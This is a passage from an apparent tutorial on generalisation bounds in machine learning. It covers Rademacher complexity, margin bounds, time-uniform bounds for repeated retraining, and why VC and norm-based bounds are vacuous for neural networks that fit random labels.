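1. Draw a ghost sample S′ of n examples, the imaginary second sample of the VC proof. For each model, R(h) is the mean of its error on S′. Since the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, the mean of Φ is at most the mean of sup [R̂(h, S′) − R̂(h, S)].
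2. The difference inside the supremum is an average of n terms f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ). Swapping z′ᵢ and zᵢ reverses the sign of a term but, as before, changes no probabilities. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ without changing the mean.
3. Separate the part that involves S′ from the part that involves S, and take the supremum of each. Each part has mean Radₙ(F), so the mean of Φ is at most 2 Radₙ(F).
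4. Apply McDiarmid's inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. If changing any one of n independent inputs changes a function by at most c, the function exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). Replacing one example changes every training error by at most 1/n, and so changes Φ by at most 1/n. The probability is then at most exp(−2nt²), as in Hoeffding's inequality.

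So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≤ 2 Radₙ(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Radₙ(F) depends on the unknown distribution, but the empirical complexity is also a function that changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality, with half the failure probability for each use, gives the form that *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) and many textbooks state:

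R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≤ 2 Rad_S(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The first term, the complexity term, accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data. The second is the confidence term. One third of it covers the random variation of Φ, and the rest covers replacing 2 Radₙ(F) with 2 Rad_S(F). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.041 and the complexity term for the threshold rules is 0.016. The whole bound is therefore 0.057, about half of the 0.11 that the VC bound gives for d = 1.

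Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked the argument with expected complexity in the proof assistant Lean 4. They had to state a condition that paper proofs usually leave implicit, namely that the supremum over models is a random variable. This may fail when there are uncountably many models, so they assumed that the functions vary continuously with the parameters, so that a countable set of models gives the same supremum.

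### Estimating the complexity from the data

Rademacher complexity depends on the sample. If all 10,000 messages had the same value of x, a threshold rule would give them all the same label. The complexity of the predictions would fall from 0.016 to 0.008, while the VC dimension would still be 1.

The Rademacher bound is also never much worse than the older bound from counting labellings. By Massart's lemma, m functions with values between −1 and 1 have complexity at most √(2 ln m / n). Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to (en/d)ᵈ labellings, so for d = 11 and n = 10,000 the complexity of the predictions is at most 0.131. This limit holds for every sample, so it also holds for the expected complexity, and the smaller confidence term of 0.012 is enough. The resulting bound is 0.143, about half the VC bound of 0.28. Bartlett and Mendelson quote a refinement without the logarithm,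 proportional to √(d/n), but its constant is unspecified.

For two-class problems there is also a direct way to measure the complexity. Replace the labels in the sample with coin tosses, find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on them, and call its average error rate over many sets of tosses e. Then

2 Rad_S(F) = 1 − 2e

For the three messages above, the best rule classifies all three correctly for half the patterns and gets one wrong for the others, so e is 1/6 and the complexity term is 2/3. If the best classifier in a larger class misclassifies 45% of messages with random labels, the term is 0.10. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that a single set of signs is enough for a good estimate. With 10,000 messages, McDiarmid's inequality implies that the minimum error for one set of signs is within 0.0136 of e, at 95% confidence.

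Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is difficult. If the optimiser stops at a worse one, the estimate of e is too high, the estimated complexity is too low, and the bound may be false. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues report in *The Impact of Unlabeled Patterns in Rademacher Complexity Theory for Kernel Classifiers* that even state-of-the-art solvers cannot find an exact solution for linear classifiers with a bounded loss once the sample exceeds a few tens of examples. The paper therefore uses approximations. For most classes, theorists instead derive an upper limit on the complexity from simpler parts.

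One such rule concerns weighted averages. Suppose the company fixes 20 keyword lists in advance and then uses the training data to choose how much weight to give each one. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but no weighted average correlates with the random signs better than the best single list in it. The set of all weighted averages therefore has the same complexity as the 20 lists, which is at most 0.0245 for 10,000 messages.

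### Contraction and linear classifiers

Models often compute a score, and the loss is a function of that score. The contraction lemma removes the loss from the calculation. A function φ is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For such a function,

Rad_S(φ ∘ F) ≤ L × Rad_S(F)

where φ ∘ F is the set of functions φ(f(z)). To prove it, start with the first example and fix all the other signs. Let A(f) be what the other examples contribute to the sum. Averaging over σ₁ gives half the supremum, over all pairs f and g in F, of

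A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(z₁)) − φ(g(z₁))

The last two terms differ by at most L|f(z₁) − g(z₁)|. Exchanging f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. This gives the original average with Lf(z₁) in place of φ(f(z₁)). Repeating this for the other examples completes the proof. Some statements of the lemma have an extra factor of 2. According to *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018), the factor appears in Ledoux and Talagrand's 1991 book, and Meir and Zhang removed it in 2003.

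The main application is to linear classifiers with score w · x. Suppose that the weight vector w has length at most B and that every feature vector x has length at most X. Then

Rad_S = (1/n) E[ sup w · (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ) ]

= (B/n) E|σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ|

≤ (B/n) √( |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|² )

≤ BX/√n

The second line holds because the best w has length B and points in the same direction as the sum. The third holds because the mean of a length is at most the square root of its mean square, and the product of the random signs for two different examples averages to zero. The bound does not depend on the number of features. The same calculation covers kernel methods such as support vector machines, which are linear in a transformed feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

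Ebtekar and colleagues show that small weights are not inherently easier to learn, and only seem to be because the class is centred on zero. Adding any fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, so B can be the largest distance from any weight vector w₀ chosen without looking at the sample.

### The margin bound

With labels +1 and −1, the margin of a linear classifier on an example is y(w · x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The zero-one loss jumps from 1 to 0 at a margin of zero, so it is not Lipschitz. The ramp loss, which can replace it, equals 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at some margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ, so it is (1/γ)-Lipschitz. It is at least the zero-one loss and at most the loss that counts every example with a margin below γ as a mistake.

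Applying the standard bound to the ramp loss, then the contraction lemma, then the limit for linear classes gives the margin bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most B satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h, S) + 2BX/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where R̂_γ is the share of training examples with a margin below γ. Raising γ makes the complexity term smaller but leaves more examples below the line. For BX/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05 the terms are as follows.

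| Examples n | Complexity term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.041 | 0.241 |
| 20,000 | 0.141 | 0.029 | 0.170 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.076 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.024 |

If the company's classifier had a million word features, counting 32-bit parameters would give a bound of 33 at 10,000 messages, compared with 0.241 here. The margin bound is useful only if most training messages have a margin of at least γ, which depends on the data. As with the earlier bounds, its seven-point fall between January and February is not an estimate of the gain.

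The confidence term in the table is larger than necessary. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that symmetrisation (the ghost-sample argument) involves the expected complexity, while contraction and similar tools work on any fixed sample. A norm-based bound such as BX/√n is the same for every sample, so it also bounds the expected complexity, and the confidence term shrinks from 0.041 to 0.012 at n = 10,000.

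B and γ must not depend on the sample. A company that wants to choose γ after training can fix a list of candidates in advance, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Giving the i-th candidate a failure probability of δ/(2i²) keeps the total below δ. At n = 10,000, the confidence term for the tenth candidate is 0.064, compared with 0.041 for a single γ fixed in advance.

The bound is looser when there are more than two classes. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) states a version for C classes whose complexity term has an extra factor of √(2C), about 4.5 for ten classes. In the paper's experiment with linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits, the Rademacher bound was looser than a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how far training moves from a distribution fixed in advance.

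### What happens as the sample grows

For a fixed class, the expected complexity never rises with n. Take n + 1 examples and leave out each one in turn. Every example is missing from one of the resulting n + 1 sets and present in the other n, so for any function f the average of σᵢf(zᵢ) over all the examples equals the average of the n + 1 leave-one-out averages. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, and each leave-one-out supremum has mean Radₙ(F). Therefore

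Radₙ₊₁(F) ≤ Radₙ(F)

The same argument applied to R(h) − R̂(h, S) shows that the expected value of the largest gap in the class never rises either. The gap of the model that training returns can rise, because that model need not have the largest gap.

The result also does not hold for every individual sample. Two messages with the same value of x give the threshold rules a complexity of 1/2. Adding a third message with a higher value of x raises the complexity to 7/12, because the rules can separate it from the other two.

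The expected complexity never rises as data accumulate, but it may stay constant. If a class can match every pattern of signs on the sample, then e = 0, the complexity term is 1, and the bound is vacuous however low the training error is. The bound stays vacuous as the sample grows, for as long as the class can still match every pattern. This can happen with large neural networks, and Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe uniform bounds over their entire parameter space as vacuous.

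In Seldin's example of student numbers and birth dates, the class contains every way of labelling 20,000 students even or odd. If every draw produced a different student, the complexity term would be 1. But students repeat, and when the same student receives both a plus and a minus sign, no labelling can match both.

| Draws n | Expected test error | Complexity term, 2 Radₙ(F) | Finite-class bound (δ = 0.05) |
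|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20,000 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.0034 | 0.35 | 0.139 |

At 10,000 draws, the Rademacher bound is below 1 but the finite-class bound is not. By 100,000 draws, the finite-class bound, which uses the zero training error, is less than half the Rademacher bound. The Rademacher term falls more slowly because it also covers assignments that are wrong about most students, and a learner with no training errors would never return those.

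### Local Rademacher complexity

If a class contains two classifiers that disagree on a share p of all messages, its losses have a Rademacher complexity of at least about 0.4√(p/n). A global bound therefore cannot fall faster than 1/√n, however accurate the trained model is.

The formula also suggests a solution, since classifiers that disagree on few messages contribute little. Local Rademacher complexity is the complexity of only the models close to the best one. *Localized Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2002) derives error bounds from such local averages and indicates how to estimate them from data without prior knowledge of the class. *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds* (Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) obtains local bounds for classes made of weighted averages.

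The argument applies the bound repeatedly, each time to a smaller neighbourhood of the best model. We ignore constants and logarithms, and assume that a model with excess risk r disagrees with the best model on a share of messages proportional to r. For a class of VC dimension d, the models within that distance then have complexity of about √(rd/n). With d = 11 and n = 10,000, the global bound limits the excess risk to about 0.033. The trained model must therefore lie in a smaller neighbourhood, whose complexity limits the excess risk to about 0.006. The next two rounds give 0.0026 and 0.0017, and the sequence converges to the solution of r = √(rd/n), which is r = d/n = 0.0011, so the rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n.

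The local bound's advantage over the global one depends on the assumption that low excess risk implies few disagreements with the best classifier. This holds if some model in the class makes no errors, because a model's excess risk then equals the share of messages on which it disagrees with the perfect one. It can also hold, with a larger constant, when the labels are only slightly noisy. It fails when a kind of message is a complaint 51% of the time. A classifier that files all such messages as other mail disagrees with the best one on every message of that kind, yet its error rate on them is only two percentage points higher. As the constant grows, the local bound loses its advantage, which is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/ε² for noisy labels.

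Later work has tried to shrink the constants. In *Global Rademacher Complexity Bounds*, Oneto, Ghio and colleagues (2015) used Talagrand's concentration inequalities to obtain rates from slow to fast with the global complexity, and they report smaller constants than other fast-rate Rademacher bounds. For linear classifiers with margins, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity and contraction to prove a bound whose 1/√n term shrinks with the share of examples that have small margins. When that share is close to zero, a term proportional to 1/n dominates. The bound has an unspecified constant, so it describes how the error scales but doesn't give a number for 10,000 messages.

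### The bound and the test error in an experiment

Anguita and colleagues compared the standard bound with measured test errors on a simple classification problem. They trained linear classifiers on small random samples of the 13,074 images of zeros and ones in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each sample they chose the size of the function class that gave the lowest bound, then tested the resulting classifier on unused images. They repeated this 30 times for each sample size.

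| Training images | Measured test error | Upper limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 194% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 142% |
| 40 | 6.3% | 103% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 66.1% |
| 200 | 2.8% | 48.1% |
| 400 | 1.9% | 34.9% |

The bound is vacuous up to 40 images and does not fall below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, until 200. At 400 images it is 18 times the test error. The generalisation gap is smaller than the test error unless the training error is zero. The confidence term accounts for much of the difference between the bound and the test error at these sizes, since with δ = 0.05 it would be 20 percentage points at 400 images.

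The bound is also a poor guide to the gain from new data. When the sample doubles from 40 to 80 images, the bound falls by 29 points and the test error by 0.65 points, a ratio of about 45. From 100 to 200, the bound falls by 18 points and the test error by 2.6, a ratio of about 7. Because the ratio varies so much, dividing the fall in the bound by a fixed number would not give a reliable estimate of the gain.

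Anguita and colleagues then used unlabelled images to tighten the bound. The complexity is computed with random labels, so extra unlabelled examples can improve the estimate and shrink the confidence term by up to a factor of three. Unlabelled images can also supply a better centre for the class of classifiers. They set aside 120 of the 400 images, ignored their labels, sorted them into two clusters and trained a classifier to separate the two. They then searched only near that classifier, using the other 280 images with their labels. The test error fell to 0.70% and the upper limit to 10.9%, still about 15 times the test error. They caution that zeros and ones form well-separated groups, which makes a good centre easy to find. Complaints and other mail may not separate so cleanly, although a company usually has plenty of unlabelled messages to try this with.

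## Keeping a bound valid at every retraining

The bounds derived so far hold with probability 1 − δ at one sample size, which the company must choose before it sees the data. A company that retrains every month computes a new bound each time and may use it to decide when to stop paying for labels. Both practices weaken the guarantee, but correcting for them loosens the bound only slightly.

### What repeated checking does to a 95% guarantee

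For each fixed n, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The company needs a bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, holds at every n simultaneously. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as whether "for all" stands outside or inside the probability statement. A bound with "for all n" inside is time-uniform.

With twelve monthly bounds at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one is false could be up to 60%. The actual chance is lower because consecutive samples share most of their messages, so their bounds tend to fail together. A test on normally distributed data that errs exactly 5% of the time at each look has about a 19% chance of at least one error over ten equally spaced looks. Hoeffding's bound is wider than such a test needs, so it fails less often.

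Stopping when the result looks good has the same effect. Suppose the true error rate of a keyword list is 8.2%, and staff will stop labelling in the first month when the upper limit on that rate falls below 8%. Each additional month of data gives another chance for a lucky sample to end the process with a false claim. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) warns that an experimenter who samples until a fixed-size test rejects a hypothesis is certain to reject it eventually, even if it is true.

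The certainty comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. The deviation of an average from its mean keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which grows without limit, while a fixed-size bound allows only a constant number. The growth is extremely slow, so for a keyword list that is wrong half the time, √(2 ln ln n) standard errors exceed Hoeffding's one-sided allowance only from about 485 million messages.

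Overlap between successive training sets does not by itself invalidate the bounds. February's 20,000 messages include January's 10,000, but they are still 20,000 independent draws from one distribution, so any bound for that sample size applies to them. The union bound then covers both months without assuming that their bounds fail independently. If the two bounds always failed together, the union bound would give twice the true failure probability, which is loose but still valid.

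### Splitting the failure probability

If the company knows it will retrain 12 times, it can give each bound a failure probability of δ/12. The one-sided Hoeffding allowance at n = 10,000 then rises from 0.0122 to 0.0166. For 120 retrainings it would be only 0.0197, because the number of retrainings appears only inside a logarithm.

Without a known end date, the shares of δ must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th retraining can have failure probability 6δ/(π²k²), and the total over all retrainings is δ. This works if the sample size at each retraining does not depend on the data. If staff may order a larger batch after a disappointing month, or stop at any message they like, the bound has to cover every possible sample size. The share for size n is then 6δ/(π²n²), and the one-sided Hoeffding allowance becomes

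√( (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + ln(π²/6)) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the numerator are 3.00, 18.42 and 0.50. The allowance is 0.033, compared with 0.012 for a single sample size. *BARS* (2026), a sequential sampling method for identifying a majority, uses the same schedule. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also splits δ over all sample sizes and notes that the bound stays valid even if sampling stops as soon as the bound is tight enough.

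*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the general rule that if a bound holds at each n for every choice of failure probability δ, replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) makes it hold at all n simultaneously. The proof uses only the union bound. The replacement loosens the bound only slightly when the bound depends on δ through ln(1/δ), as the Hoeffding, finite-class, VC and Rademacher bounds do. A bound proportional to 1/δ would grow by a factor of more than n².

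### Ville's inequality for one fixed model

Unlike the union bound, a martingale argument uses the fact that the average loss after 10,001 messages is almost the same as after 10,000. Let R be the test error of a model chosen before the sample is drawn, and let Z₁, Z₂, … be its losses on successive messages, each between 0 and 1.

1. Fix λ > 0 and imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. After each message, the wealth is multiplied by exp(λ(R − Z) − λ²/8). It usually grows when the model makes fewer mistakes than its test error implies, so great wealth is a sign of a misleadingly good sample.
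2. By Hoeffding's lemma, the mean of exp(λ(R − Z)) is at most exp(λ²/8). The multiplier therefore has a mean of at most 1, whatever happened before, and the game is never favourable to the gambler. A process whose expected next value is never above its current value is a supermartingale.
3. Let the gambler stop on first reaching 1/δ, or after N messages if that comes sooner. No stopping rule makes an unfavourable game favourable, so the mean final wealth is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This is true for every N, so it covers all sample sizes.
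4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wealth therefore stays below 1/δ for ever. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn gives, for all n at once,

R − R̂ < λ/8 + ln(1/δ)/(λn)

where R̂ is the average loss on the first n messages. Step 3 is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Markov's inequality alone would cover only one n. The gambler is a standard illustration, which *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also uses.

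λ determines the sample size at which the bound is tight. With λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n₀), the allowance at n = n₀ is exactly Hoeffding's, 0.0122 for n₀ = 10,000, and the bound also holds at every other sample size. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues point out in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) that a 1997 result of David Blackwell strengthens Hoeffding's inequality in this way. But the allowance never falls below λ/8, here 0.0061, however many messages arrive.

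To make the allowance shrink to zero, statisticians combine many values of λ. They either average the gamblers' wealth over a range of λ, or divide the sample sizes into stretches that grow geometrically and give each stretch its own λ and its own share of δ. Only about log₂ n stretches fit below n if each is twice as long as the last, so the cost depends on ln ln n instead of ln n. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a closed formula of this type. For one side and losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

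0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / n )

The law of the iterated logarithm rules out any faster rate. The formula is convenient, but tighter bounds exist. A numerical version in the same paper is at most twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in n.

The table shows the allowance for one fixed model with δ = 0.05, when 10,000 messages arrive each month.

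| Method | n = 10,000 | n = 120,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one size only | 0.0122 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 |
| δ/12 for each of 12 retrainings | 0.0166 | 0.0048 | not covered |
| 6δ/(π²k²) at the k-th retraining | 0.0132 | 0.0059 | 0.0025 |
| 6δ/(π²n²) at size n | 0.0331 | 0.0106 | 0.0039 |
| Ville, one λ chosen for 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
| Ville, many λ (closed formula) | 0.0202 | 0.0059 | 0.0021 |

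If a company retrains on a fixed monthly schedule, a union bound over the numbered retrainings does about as well as the closed-form martingale bound through the first year. The martingale bound is clearly better when staff may stop at any message.

### How much the martingale methods save

Learning theorists disagree about whether this advantage matters for generalisation bounds. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, dismiss naive union bounds over time as too loose, "falling short theoretically, practically, and aesthetically". They extend the gambler's argument from one model to PAC-Bayes bounds, whose complexity term is a divergence from a distribution fixed in advance. When a supermartingale is available, the time-uniform bound is as tight as the original. Otherwise, it is looser by at most a constant factor and a term in ln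 ln n.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reply that, for PAC-Bayes bounds with a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ, martingale methods only remove a logarithmic factor. The union bound adds 2 ln n + 0.5 to the numerator, or 18.9 at n = 10,000. This is much larger than the 3.0 that ln(1/δ) contributes for a single model, but small compared with a complexity term in the hundreds or millions. Chugg and colleagues therefore have the stronger case when testing one model, while Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues have the stronger case when bounding a large class.

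Some researchers see the main benefit of martingales in settings where examples depend on one another. If the bound at each sample size assumes independence, a union bound over sizes does not make it valid for dependent data. Martingales also help with i.i.d. data when the model changes as data arrive, provided each new example is used to test the current model before it joins the training set.

Manole and Ramdas (2021), in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences*, derived a time-uniform Rademacher bound. They start from the leave-one-out argument that the expected largest gap in a class never rises with n. A time-reversed version of Ville's inequality then shows that a bound on the largest gap at 10,000 examples also holds, with the same δ, for every larger sample. That bound doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so they apply the inequality again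 each time the sample doubles, with a share of δ for each doubling. At size n, the resulting bound uses the Rademacher complexity of a sample half as large, which is 41% higher than the complexity at n if complexity falls as 1/√n.

They describe the loss as iterated logarithms and small constants. If the j-th doubling is given a share 6δ/(π²j²) of the failure probability, their confidence term at n = 10,000 is about 0.083. The ordinary two-sided Rademacher bound with δ replaced by 6δ/(π²n²) has a confidence term of 0.034 and uses the complexity of the full sample. The martingale version has the better rate, but its confidence term is smaller only when n exceeds about 10⁴⁶.

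### Results from 2025 and 2026

Koning and van Meer (2025) show in *Anytime Validity is Free* that anytime validity need not reduce a test's power at a single planned sample size N. Their method starts from any valid test on N observations and computes, at each earlier n, the probability that the test will eventually reject, given the data so far and assuming that the hypothesis is true. The sequence of these probabilities is valid under any stopping rule and equals the original test at N.

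In their example, the classical test of whether a normal mean is 0 rejects with probability 91% when the mean is 0.3 and N = 100. The most popular sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios much as the gambler multiplies wealth, rejects with probability 79% even if the mean of 0.3 is known in advance, and 47% if it has to be estimated. The new construction also rejects with probability 91%. So if the company plans to compare two models once, after a fixed number of fresh messages, it can follow the result as the messages arrive without weakening the final test.

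Optimality at every sample size is a stronger requirement, and *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (Corenflos, 2026) proves that some loss can be unavoidable. The paper considers the problem of telling normal data with variance 1 from normal data with variance s² when the mean is unknown. If s < 1, a gambler who uses a single strategy for all sample sizes up to T must, at some of them, have a lower expected logarithm of wealth than the best strategy planned for that size would give. The shortfall grows like (1 − s²) ln ln T. For s = 0.5, raising T from 10,000 to 100 million adds only about 0.5 to this leading term. If s ≥ 1, the shortfall stays bounded.

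Other new work bounds the error of the training algorithm itself. Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar (2025), in *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms*, study procedures that update a model after each observation, including stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step to reduce the loss on each new example. Their bound on the squared distance from the best parameters holds at all steps t at once and shrinks as (ln ln t)/t. They assume only that the error starts small with high probability and shrinks by a suitable fraction at each step, apart from controlled noise, and they prove that no better rate is possible under these conditions. For gradient descent, the result covers losses with enough curvature around the optimum, which the losses of large neural networks generally lack. *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026)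 lists several such bounds for the average of the parameters over the run.

### The share of the looseness that comes from repeated checking

At n = 10,000, the 6δ/(π²n²) rule loosens the bounds more than the other repairs do, so it gives a pessimistic estimate of their effect. The next table applies it to the one-sided bounds from the earlier sections, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The margin bound uses BX/γ = 10 and the smaller confidence term.

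| Bound | One sample size | All sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword list | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Linear classifier, 11 parameters of 32 bits | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| Linear classifier, VC dimension 11 | 0.280 | 0.306 |
| Linear classifier, margin bound | 0.212 | 0.233 |
| Class with 1 million parameters of 32 bits | 33.30 | 33.30 |

Making a bound hold at all sample sizes nearly triples the allowance for one keyword list, but adds only 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points to the bounds for linear classifiers. For the million-parameter class, the bound is already vacuous at one sample size and changes only in the fifth decimal place.

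## What the bounds say about neural networks

A class with a million 32-bit parameters has a bound of 33 at 10,000 examples, and a million parameters is few for a neural network. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, fit the training data perfectly and still make few errors on new data. Theorists have tried to explain this with the VC dimension and with Rademacher bounds that depend on the size of the weights.

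### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

The VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of parameters, but that of a ReLU network also grows with depth. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, up to constant factors, a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most WL ln W, and some such networks reach WL ln(W/L).

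One lower bound on the VC dimension of neural networks comes from a network that stores labels in its weights. The labels form a table with 100,000 rows and 10 columns, with an arbitrary 0 or 1 in each cell, and each input names one cell. The ten labels in each row are the binary digits of a single number, which the network uses as a weight. The first layer picks out the weight for the input's row. The later layers extract its digits one at a time, using five layers per digit, and the network outputs the digit for the input's column. Changing the weights can produce any other table, so the network shatters a million inputs with 53 layers and only 100,322 parameters.

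Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated upper bounds on the VC dimension of networks that they had trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Every network had a training error of 0.2% or less, and the test set had 10,000 images.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Upper limit on VC dimension | Test error |
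|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 56 million | 1.8% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3% |

The limit varies by a factor of seven, while the test error stays between 1.3% and 1.8%. The network with the lowest test error has the second-highest limit.

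A later refinement by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues has explicit constants and lowers the limit on the first network's VC dimension from 26 million to 15.3 million. This makes no practical difference to the VC bound derived earlier. Two samples of 55,000 images have at most 2¹¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so the bound cannot exceed √(16 ln 2), or 3.3, and for this network it equals that maximum. It would fall below 1 only at about 670 million images, about 12,000 times the training set. Counting the networks that 32-bit parameters can represent gives a bound of 9.8.

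A sharper upper limit on the VC dimension would not make this approach work, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy point out that an MNIST network with only 72 hidden units already has more parameters than the training set has images, which makes bounds that hold for every distribution vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

The VC dimension concerns the set of inputs that is easiest to shatter, and real images might be harder. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and training the same networks on the same images with the same settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no method can predict them for new images better than chance.

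The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that includes 50,000 for training. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two are plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units. All figures are for training without added regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

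| Network | Parameters | Test error, correct labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

With correct labels, the training error is zero in all four cases, so the test error equals the generalisation gap. For the small Inception network, random labels raise the gap from 14 to 90 percentage points with the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

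Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d features each. The proof projects the examples onto a line, where they land at n different points, and places one ReLU unit just before each point. Each unit affects only the points after it, so the output weights can be chosen to match the labels one by one from left to right. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction takes 102,352 weights.

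For two classes, the complexity term is 1 minus twice the best classifier's average error on random labels. Dziugaite and Roy trained their 600-unit network on random binary labels for the 55,000 MNIST images and reached a training error of 0.7%. The best classifier's error can be no higher, so with 95% confidence the complexity term is at least 0.97. Any Rademacher bound on the whole class of such networks is therefore practically vacuous, including for the network in the first table, whose gap was 1.7 points.

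The same experiment shows that the class contains bad models even when the labels are correct. Random binary labels are correct for about half of the images. A network that fits all the labels classifies those 27,500 images correctly but does no better than chance on new images. Its generalisation gap on the correctly labelled half is about 50 percentage points, so a bound that holds for every network in the class must allow a gap that large.

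*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results undermine the reply that the optimiser only reaches a small and simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. Regularisation does not explain the results either. On ImageNet with correct labels, Zhang and colleagues found that switching off all regularisers lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% of random guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. Weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but this was an exception.

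The argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the weights. Training on correct labels may lead to different weights from training on random ones, so such a bound could differ between the two cases.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

For linear classifiers, limiting the length of the weight vector gave a complexity of BX/√n whatever the number of features. For neural networks, the argument removes one layer at a time. If the norm of the last layer's weights is limited, the complexity of the network is at most that limit times the complexity of a single unit in the layer below. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, and the argument repeats for the next layer down. The resulting bound contains the product of the norm limits for all the layers.

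In 2015 Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro proved a bound of this kind, in which every layer also costs a factor of 2. It uses the path norm φ. To calculate φ, multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output, ignoring minus signs, and add up the products for all paths. For a network with d layers and D input features, as Dziugaite and Roy state it,

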